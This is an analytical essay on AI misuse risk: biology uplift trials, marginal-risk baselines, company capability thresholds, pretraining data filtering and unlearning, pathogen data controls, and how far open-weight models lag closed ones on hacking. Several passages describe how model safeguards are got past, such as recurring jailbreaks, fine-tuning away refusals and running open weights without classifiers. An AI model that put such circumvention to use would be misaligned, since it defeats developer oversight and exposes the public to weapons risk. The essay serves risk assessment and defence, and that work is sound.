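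*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether such models help beginners with laboratory work. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Researchers gave 77 of them language models and the internet, and the other 76 the internet alone. For eight weeks, participants worked without guidance in an equipped laboratory, on tasks resembling the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They tried to produce a type of virus common in gene therapy. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety classifiers were switched off.

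Only 4 people with the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 (6.6%) without them. But the models seem to have helped with some of the work. In growing cells, 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The model group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that the models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

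So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. The participants also had an easier job than a terrorist would, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. But the participants used models from mid-2025, and stronger ones were available by the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, cites evidence that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

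### Trials on computers and on paper

Models help novices far more when the work is done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper reports this as a 4.16-fold improvement, but that figure is a ratio of odds and slightly overstates the change in accuracy. Novices with models beat experts without them on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison.

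Models may have helped on other tasks largely by helping participants find the right paper. On a long virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key research paper, and the group with models did no better than the group without. This evidence is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

The gap between on-screen and laboratory results is unsurprising, because a novice in a laboratory has to recognise contaminated cells and notice when a model has recommended the wrong reagent. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and catch more errors. None of these trials tested experienced biologists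 in the laboratory, which is a serious omission if they are the first people a model could make dangerous.

Amazon tested planning instead of laboratory work. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used only a search engine, some used an unreleased model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

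The researchers decided in advance that an improvement in scores would count as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones. Only radiological attacks met this test. In every domain, experts rated some of the model's instruction as equal to an expert's, including 19% of the biological cases, so good instruction did not by itself produce much better plans. Amazon then added safeguards to the model, and improvements stayed below the thresholds in a repeat test.

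Such a strict standard rarely raises a false alarm, but it may miss real uplift, which is the more serious mistake in a safety test. The plans were also never carried out, so the experts could only guess whether they would work.

Reflection ran a smaller trial before releasing Beam. Twenty people without science backgrounds had five hours to plan a reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helps novices.

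The trial cannot support that conclusion, because it had no group working without AI. Ten users are also too few to rule out a rare success. If a model enabled one novice in twenty to write a good plan, there would still be a 60% chance that none of the ten did. The person who scored 56 deserves more attention than the averages, since one competent attacker could start a pandemic.

Even a precise measure of uplift would not give the probability of an attack, because most people who learn to make a virus have no wish to release it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a future trial finding that models made novices five times as successful with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. In the worked example, a doubling would raise the attack probability to 0.020%, and withholding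 for six months would lead to 5 fewer expected deaths than even a protected release.

### Choosing the baseline

The trials also use different baselines. Hong and colleagues compared AI with no AI, whereas Reflection compared its model with a rival's. A model could greatly help novices compared with having no AI, yet add nothing to what they can already download.

Reflection rates a model's risk as "Limited" if it does not materially expand the threats that comparable open-weight models already pose. A good argument for this rule is that anyone who wants to misuse an open model can use Kimi K3, so withholding Beam would do little to stop them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise treats the added risk as minimal if an open model only reproduces abilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere.

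The baseline rises with each release. Suppose ten companies each publish a model in turn, and each model raises the chance of an attack by 5% over the previous one. Each company could truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they would raise the chance by 63%.

A fixed baseline avoids this. For new kinds of weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests comparing with a world that has only the best models of 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. But a fixed baseline can lead a developer to withhold something that attackers already have. A developer would do best to report both comparisons, using the current baseline to decide on its own release and the fixed one to warn governments how far the danger has grown.

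It also matters whether attackers can obtain the alternative. A closed model with good safeguards does little to justify publishing an equally capable open one, because criminals cannot get the same help from the closed model. The comparison can also go out of date. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that users can weaken a model's protections by training it further after release, and recommends new tests after any material change.

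The US government used marginal risk to decide its position on open models. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report found too little evidence either to justify restricting published weights or to rule out restrictions in future. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence, and be ready to act if the risks grew. That was a reasonable position at the time, but it works only if the government can recognise a dangerous model before someone publishes it.

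### Offence and defence

A release can also make harm less likely than it would be without the release, because defenders get the model too. In that case, the formula gives a negative marginal risk.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that criminals exploit 100 software flaws a year. A new model doubles the number they can find to 200, but defenders use the same model to fix some of those flaws first. The release makes people safer only if defenders fix more than half of the 200. Fixing 60% leaves criminals with 80 flaws, while fixing 30% leaves them with 140. In the first weeks, before anyone has installed the repairs, criminals can use all the flaws they find, so a release that makes people safer over a year may still put them at greater risk in the first month.

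A test of hacking ability therefore measures only part of a model's effect on the balance between offence and defence. Reflection tested Beam on 50 challenges that required it to break into a system or solve a similar puzzle to recover a hidden piece of text. A developer would also have to measure how quickly defenders can use the model to find and repair flaws, and how quickly users install the repairs. Defences against a pandemic virus come slowly, so there is much less to measure on the defensive side.

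### How companies set thresholds

Companies usually decide in advance which abilities call for which protections. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company's policy requires stronger safeguards or forbids release.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a known type of potentially catastrophic weapon. Anthropic's protections at this level include classifiers that screen requests and answers, exemptions for trusted users, and rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards. A model reaches the higher threshold if it could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Anthropic says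 safeguards and security at that level should hold even against attackers with plenty of money and staff.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework also has two levels. A model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat is "Critical" and needs sufficient safeguards even during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its September 2025 version, defines "critical capability levels". The company uses early-warning tests to show when a model may be approaching one, and prepares a response before the model reaches it.

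To decide whether a model has crossed one of these lines, people have to judge what counts as "significant" help, and two companies could judge the same trial differently. No test score settles the question, and Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will be decisive.

The frameworks also leave out important cases. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public largely because of its hacking ability, but the model's *System Card* (2026) states in a footnote that the company's scaling policy had not required this. Hacking was not one of the policy's four risk categories, which were known chemical or biological weapons, new chemical or biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research. Anthropic judged the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible". It thought the risk from new ones would stay low even with a general release, though with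 substantial uncertainty.

Anthropic has also made its commitments more conditional. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, it has separated what it will do regardless of competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot follow alone. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. This applies marginal-risk reasoning to a whole company, and it may well be correct, but if every company reasons the same way, none of them will stop.

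### What a misuse safety case must show

Once a model crosses a threshold, the developer has to show that its protections are good enough. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Under Anthropic's policy, the developer should make a similar case, called a "strong argument". At the lower biological threshold, the developer should show that using its products or stealing the model's weights will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

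A convincing case would need threat profiles that cover the likely attackers, to answer the objection that the developer tested against the wrong ones. It would also need evidence of how much time and skill the red team had, in case someone objects that the team gave up too early. NIST also suggests testing the model with and without its safeguards, which shows how much of the protection comes from them and how much from the model's lack of ability.

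The case must also hold over time. Suppose a method of getting past the safeguards appears online once a month and works for three days before the developer blocks it. Averaged over the month, the safeguards would appear to stop 90% of attempts, but they would stop almost nothing tried by an attacker who waited for those three days. A developer should therefore report how quickly it detects and closes such gaps, as well as how often attacks fail.

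In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants who had AI models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the safeguards. A developer therefore cannot assume that its safeguards will stop novices from getting help with dual-use biology. But many of the questions were ordinary laboratory problems that a safeguard perhaps should not block, so the result does not show that the same people could have got help with a weapon.

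The argument has to address theft separately. NIST advises developers to build a model whose safety depends on secrecy only if they have sufficiently reduced the risk of theft. Beam, an open-weight model, refused about 65% of high-risk biology requests, more than most of its rivals. But users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so the case for publishing Beam has to rest on its limited abilities or on the availability of similar models.

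### Developers judging their own products

A developer usually chooses the threat profiles, the baseline, the tests and the pass mark, and it makes money if the model passes. This can affect the result even if the developer is honest. Someone who hopes to release a model will more easily accept a trial with ten people in each group if its result is reassuring than if it is worrying.

Outside evaluators reduce the problem but do not remove it. Reflection hired Nemesys Insights to develop the scoring for its influenza trial, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* says the client can adjust the weights given to different parts of a plan. Researchers from the same firm co-authored Amazon's study. The trial by Hong and colleagues was more independent, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for it and had a seat on its advisory board. The funders had no authority over the trial's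 design.

Readers often lack the information to check a company's conclusions. Gupta and colleagues cite a review in which no developer's model report met a standard set of criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a full account of how a model helped plan an attack could help future attackers. A government agency or trusted reviewer could still see the details withheld from the public.

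Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what good risk assessment looks like. It thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide which developers must provide safety arguments and whether those arguments are adequate. Until then, it aims to have credible outsiders review its risk reports. This is better than no review, but reviewers have much less power if they can only criticise a release and not stop it.

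Independent estimates can also be inaccurate. Before the laboratory trial's results came out, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of the participants with models would complete the core tasks, and 12% of those without. The real figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. NIST recommends comparing past risk assessments with what happened, which would at least show whether a developer tends to be too cautious or too relaxed. Setting the pass mark before seeing the data, as Amazon did, also takes little effort and stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever it found was acceptable.

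## Training a model without the dangerous capability

A safety case would be much simpler if the model had never learned the dangerous material. Language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text from a huge collection of documents. A developer can try to keep a model from learning about a subject by leaving documents about it out of that collection.

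### How filtering works

The developer has to choose what to exclude, filter the data, train the model, and test whether it lacks the dangerous ability but keeps related useful ones. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few detailed public accounts of all four steps. Most of the team worked at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

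Researchers wanted a model that lacked knowledge of biology useful for weapons. To measure this safely, they used an existing test of harmless facts closely related to the dangerous ones. One question is which viral vector (a virus adapted to carry genes into cells) works well in both dividing and non-dividing cells. Gene therapists need to know this too, so even a carefully chosen exclusion removes some knowledge that has legitimate uses.

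The filter had two stages. The first searched each document for key terms such as "pathogen", which a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the excluded subjects. More than 91% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and were kept without further checks. A small classifier then checked whether each flagged document was about the excluded subjects or only used similar words. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total.

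The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, one on all the data and the others on filtered data. All the models had the same design and the same amount of training text, so any large difference between them should come from the filter.

It is hard to test whether a model lacks knowledge, because a model can answer some multiple-choice questions correctly without knowing the subject. On the original test, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while guessing randomly among the four options scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no loss in subjects unrelated to biology.

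This is a good result, but it comes from small models and a test of factual knowledge. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model had passed 50% on the original test, so that model was never close to the best models of its day.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model falsehoods about the forbidden subject, but it didn't help. They had another model rewrite the excluded papers with errors in them, then mixed the altered versions into the training data. Some models even scored higher on the weapons-related test afterwards, perhaps because the false papers had made them familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

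### Better filters and bigger models

Anthropic tried filtering material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of classifier. They had no labelled documents for testing the classifiers, so they asked language models to write harmful and harmless examples. The most accurate classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model given written instructions, but running it over the whole dataset would have cost too much, so they used a much smaller model.

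The researchers trained pairs of models, one on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. Filtering reduced accuracy on a weapons-related test from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop in general knowledge, coding or prose. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because guessing would score 25%, and the model's lead over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The absolute drop was modest, but the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with.

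Chen and colleagues also tried using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second step after the smaller classifier. Oddly, a model trained on data filtered this way did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the invented documents they had used to choose the classifiers differ too much from real ones. A developer therefore has to test a filter by training a model on the filtered data, not only by checking how well the filter sorts examples.

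Both experiments removed whole documents. But an otherwise harmless web page may contain one dangerous paragraph, and the developer must either discard the page or let the model learn from the paragraph. Even small fragments can matter, since GPT-2 picked up some basic French from short phrases scattered through English pages.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tested the method by trying to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. On medical text, their largest model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents instead, the model did as well as an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing.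 The model with token filtering scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and lost a little of its knowledge of biology.

Filtering also worked better for larger models. This is encouraging, since the models that worry people are far larger than the largest one Rathi and Radford trained, which had 1.8 billion parameters. They warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that any filter misses. In their experiments, small increases in labelling errors also made filtering noticeably less effective. A more aggressive filter can make up for a poor classifier, but it weakens the model in other subjects.

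Token filtering leaves a model ignorant of a subject, but the model can still be trained to refuse questions about it. After some training in refusal, models with token filtering refused medical questions at up to twice the rate of the unfiltered model and answered ordinary questions as before. Models with document filtering did much worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A developer could therefore use token filtering and refusals together.

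It is hard to know how far companies have adopted any of this. OpenAI said it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of the open-weight model it released in 2025. Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, complained in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that the big companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. Reflection filtered sexual content and unnecessary personal data out of Beam's training material but, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, left filters tailored to individual harms for the future, which seems the wrong order for a company that publishes its weights.

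### Removing knowledge after training

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, the most expensive stage, so a company that discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model would have to retrain it from scratch. Unlearning is the cheaper alternative, which adjusts a trained model's parameters to remove particular knowledge while leaving the rest alone.

One common method, RMU, trains the model on two sets of text. It pushes the model's internal activity in a random direction on hazardous text and keeps that activity close to its original state on harmless text. If this works, the model can no longer handle the hazardous subject but otherwise behaves normally.

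O'Brien and colleagues compared their filter with circuit breaking, a related method that disrupts a model's processing of harmful text. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions, and filtering on the harder version. Neither did much damage to general abilities. Question-answering tests alone therefore give little reason to prefer one method to the other.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) points out that unlearning methods change parameters the model also uses for its general abilities. These methods also tend to suppress knowledge without erasing it. Abilities removed this way are usually much easier to restore than abilities kept out by filtering the training data. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) concludes that existing unlearning methods are weaker than they appear, which should worry anyone who relies on them to certify that a model is safe.

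A third approach trains the model on the dangerous material but confines the resulting knowledge to a designated set of parameters that the developer can later delete. One training run then produces two models, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. Like filtering, this requires training from scratch, because the knowledge in an ordinary finished model is already spread across its parameters.

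### Leaving viruses out of biological models

Filtering has been used most visibly in specialised biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes a model trained on 9 trillion base pairs of DNA, the "letters" of the genetic code. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including plants, animals and people. For the open version of ESM3, a model that can design proteins, EvolutionaryScale removed data on viruses and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents, according to the company's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*.

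ESM3 and Evo 2 both performed poorly on tasks involving the viruses excluded from their training data. ESM3 lost little performance on other tasks. It is harder to say how much of Evo 2's weakness came from the filtering, because nobody has an unfiltered version to compare it with.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues made that comparison with a different model in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). They trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and the researchers compared the ranking with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement. The table shows how much the correlation improved from the smallest model to the largest.

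| Proteins tested | Improvement without filtering | Improvement with viral proteins removed |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 |

The filter removed most of the improvement on viruses that a larger model would have gained, with almost no effect on anything else. But the loss varied widely by virus family. In the largest model, the correlation fell by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and by only 0.018 for the influenza family. An average over all viruses can therefore look reassuring even when the filter has barely reduced the model's performance on an important one. The tests measure how well a model handles viral proteins, and nobody yet knows how to convert that score into a risk of harm.

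Maiwald and colleagues found that the exclusion did not hold up once someone had the model's weights, and Scale AI reached a similar conclusion about Evo 2. For open models, they suggest also controlling access to the models or to the data that could be used to train them on the missing subject.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in February 2026, proposes controls on dual-use pathogen data. It develops an earlier general appeal to prevent harmful uses of biological AI, which more than 100 researchers had endorsed, into a system of five Biosecurity Data Levels. The levels are named after the biosafety levels used in laboratories but don't correspond to them. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), gives examples for each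 level and suggests how to control access.

| Level | Data covered | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All other biological data, the vast majority | Open |
| 1 | Genetic sequences, protein sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with records of use |
| 2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics move between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Users with accredited identities |
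| 3 | What makes viruses from families likely to infect people spread, cause severe disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of the intended use |
| 4 | Variants from families likely to cause human pandemics that spread better, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains | Screening before access |

At the two highest levels, scientists would work in secure computing environments. They would bring their programs to the data and take away only results that someone had checked. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way through a system called OpenSAFELY, though they don't use it to train large AI models. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that working this way would be expensive, and want Congress to pay for a shared platform so that small laboratories can take part.

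Bloomfield and colleagues propose that an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, write the rules. They don't want the main funder of American biomedical research in charge, because it may be too close to the scientists it supports. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting it, and a local or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The Board would review the more worrying kinds of experiment itself, and scientists could appeal to a separate body. The rules would also apply to private companies, which many earlier biosafety policies left out.

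The proposal covers only newly created data. Existing datasets are already on computers around the world, and Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) notes that nobody can recall high-risk data once they reach the open web. Restricting existing datasets now would burden honest researchers without removing the copies people already have. New data are easier to control because they come from laboratory experiments that take money and skill, which gives someone a chance to decide who gets them.

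Whether this would be enough depends on what a model can work out from the old data. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that models can learn little about how a virus behaves from sequences alone, and need experimental results to predict, for example, how easily it spreads. Yet they note that several existing models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If larger models can do this well, the proposal will need revision. The evidence from Maiwald and colleagues is more encouraging. Removing some viral families from the training data mostly affected predictions about those families, which suggests that models don't easily make up for the missing data by learning from other families.

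The rules could also hinder research during an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) suggests they might have restricted much of the early research on how mutations in the coronavirus affected its ability to enter cells and escape antibodies. Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This would help only if someone lifted them in the first days, when it may not yet be clear how serious the outbreak is. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has proposed similar tiers for access to the biological models themselves.

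### What filtering cannot remove

Filtering suits knowledge that comes from a small number of identifiable documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why it works for the details of virology but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which don't require precise facts. Other researchers filtered abusive text out of training data and found that some of the resulting models were easier to provoke into bad behaviour.

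Hacking is more a skill than a body of facts, and Mythos Preview acquired it without specific training, as Mosk (2026) also notes in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*. Even if a developer deleted every published exploit from the training data, the model might still be able to read a program, guess where it could fail and test that guess. To prevent that, the developer would probably have to make the model worse at programming.

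Biology differs from software because its facts are harder to work out. A program's code determines what the program will do, and a model with a computer can run it in seconds. How a virus behaves depends on so many processes in the living body that someone usually has to do an experiment to find out. If the results are missing from the training data, a model may not be able to infer them. Leaving out such data will become less effective if models become good at predicting biology from the data that remain public.

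Users can also supply the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models then did well, although they had not been trained on the subject. Circuit breaking was more useful here, since models with that protection often failed to use the passage. But a person who has already found the right paper could read it without the model, so the model may add little danger when the paper states the answer plainly. It could add more when the user has twenty papers and needs help combining them.

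A company that runs its own model could use the same property by training the model without the sensitive material and connecting it to a database of that material only for trusted users. A vaccine researcher would get the papers and a model that can read them, while an anonymous user would get neither.

This would help with questions that a paper can answer, but probably less with the predictions that Evo 2 and ESM3 make, which depend on patterns across many sequences. For example, a vaccine maker could prepare for the next natural strain by using a model to predict which mutations let a virus escape immunity, but would lose that help if the developer excluded the virus data. The size of this loss is unknown because the experiments measured predictions about viral proteins, not progress on vaccines. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) observes that the most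 competitive AI systems start from vast amounts of general data, which suggests that large exclusions could make a model less capable.

Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. Vaccine researchers would keep the tool they need, but the developer would again have to protect the complete model's weights and decide whom to trust with it.

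## How long withholding lasts and what the time is for

A developer that reserves its complete model for trusted users can guard its own weights, but it can't stop another company from training and publishing a similar model. Withholding therefore usually delays the spread of a capability without preventing it. The benefit of the delay depends on how long it lasts and what people do in the meantime.

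### Restricting the frontier or a fixed capability

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a reply to the strategy of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, Helen Toner distinguishes two things a government might try to restrict. One is the frontier, the most capable models at any given time. Training them takes the largest datacentres and costs more each year, so only a few companies can do it, and a government can keep watching those companies as the technology advances. The other is a fixed capability, such as enough skill to help a novice hack the US power grid. The first model to have it may be extremely expensive, but the cost of reaching the same level then falls quickly.

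Misuse is mostly a problem of fixed capabilities, because a terrorist needs only a model that is good enough, not the best one. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could guard a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective each year.

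The language model GPT-3 shows how fast costs can fall. According to Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, training it in 2020 took at least $4.6 million of computing, and two years later a company called Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. If costs kept falling at that rate, a capability that first cost *C* would cost this much to reproduce after *t* years:

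*cost = C × 10^(−t/2)*

If costs fell tenfold every two years, a $100 million capability would cost $10 million after two years, $1 million after four and $100,000 after six. One company's claim about one model is weak evidence for a general rate, but the number of capable developers has also grown. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 required.

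Running a model gets cheaper too. *Open-weight models*, a collection of measurements by the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. This is why Toner thinks export controls on chips can limit who builds the largest datacentres but are useless for stopping somebody with eight chips in a basement.

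### How far behind open-weight models are

The delay usually ends, at the latest, when someone publishes the weights of a model with the same capability. Evaluators estimate how long that takes by matching a new open-weight model with an older closed model that performs about as well, then counting the months between their releases.

Two government bodies do this for hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and new results in December, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measures Chinese models across five fields, including cyber. Epoch AI publishes separate estimates for general ability and for hacking. The hacking estimates are in Lee and Barry (2026), *Open-weight models trail closed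 models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*.

| What the evaluators tested | Open-weight model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | The best models since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Five fields combined | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | CAISI, May 2026 |
| Separate hacking skills | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI, July 2026 |
| Attacks on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | AISI, July 2026 |
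| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | The best open models | About 7 months | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
| Hacking benchmarks combined | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Lee and Barry, October 2026 |
| Attacks on better-defended simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 months, or 5 until the weights came out | AISI, December 2026 |

AISI had measured a longer lag on hacking, 6 to 10 months, for models released between January and September 2025. The attack on the simulated network in its July tests has 32 steps, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI has few such networks and treats the results as weaker evidence than those from its 70 shorter tasks. The network also had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so matching an older model there doesn't prove that either model could break into a well-run company.

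In July it was unclear whether open models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, largely settled the question by matching Mythos 5, a model from June. By then, closed models had improved further. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. If the lag stays the same, an open-weight model could do this in the first half of 2027.

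The estimates depend heavily on the choice of test. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models that were two months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, included some that were not public, and put the lag at eight months. CAISI's figure seems more trustworthy because a developer can tune a model to well-known tests, even unintentionally. *How far behind are open models* likewise finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often use open models through outside hosting companies, which may serve degraded versions.

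A short lag can also mean a big difference in ability. AISI and CAISI jointly tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, on developing exploits for 41 flaws in Google's Chrome browser. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%. Yet Mosk cites a CAISI score of 40.7 on the same benchmark for GPT-5.5, which was three months older than Kimi K3. If the two tests are comparable, Kimi K3 was well behind mainly because the American models had improved so quickly.

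None of these figures measures the lag for help with pathogens, and AISI warns against extending its results to other capabilities. The lags are also measured from a closed model's release, but the developer and its partners may have had the capability for some time before then. Mosk notes that the first companies in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme of early access for defenders, were already using Mythos Preview in March, a month before the public heard about it.

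### How a capability spreads

A rival can develop the capability independently. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai announced the model in August, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and nothing Anthropic did with its own model could have prevented Z.ai from developing GLM-5.3. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 at finding known vulnerabilities and ranked third at exploiting them, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

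A rival can also learn from the original model by distillation, which means training its own model on a large number of the original's answers. This requires only an account, not the weights. But a model can't easily pick up an ability that never appears in those answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's poor results on exploits. If American models had refused most requests for exploits, a model trained on their answers would have had few to imitate. When a company keeps a model entirely in-house, outsiders have no answers to train on, so withholding can slow down a rival that relies on distillation.

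If someone steals the weights, the lag disappears for the thief, and for everyone else if the thief posts the model online. Authorised copies can also leak. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama model appeared online a week after the company began giving it to researchers on request.

Publishing a model's weights spreads a capability the most, because it makes one developer's model available to everyone. Publication can also follow any of the other ways a capability spreads. For example, a company that has caught up through independent work or distillation can publish its model the same day.

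### Why published weights cannot be recalled

Deleting the original weights does not remove copies that people have already downloaded. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. It also acknowledged that it would have no control over how people used or altered the model after publication, Axios reports.

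Safeguards don't survive publication well because many aren't part of the model. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave out the classifiers, record-keeping and account checks. Training a model to refuse does change its weights, but a user can train it again until it stops refusing. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while adapting it to their own work.

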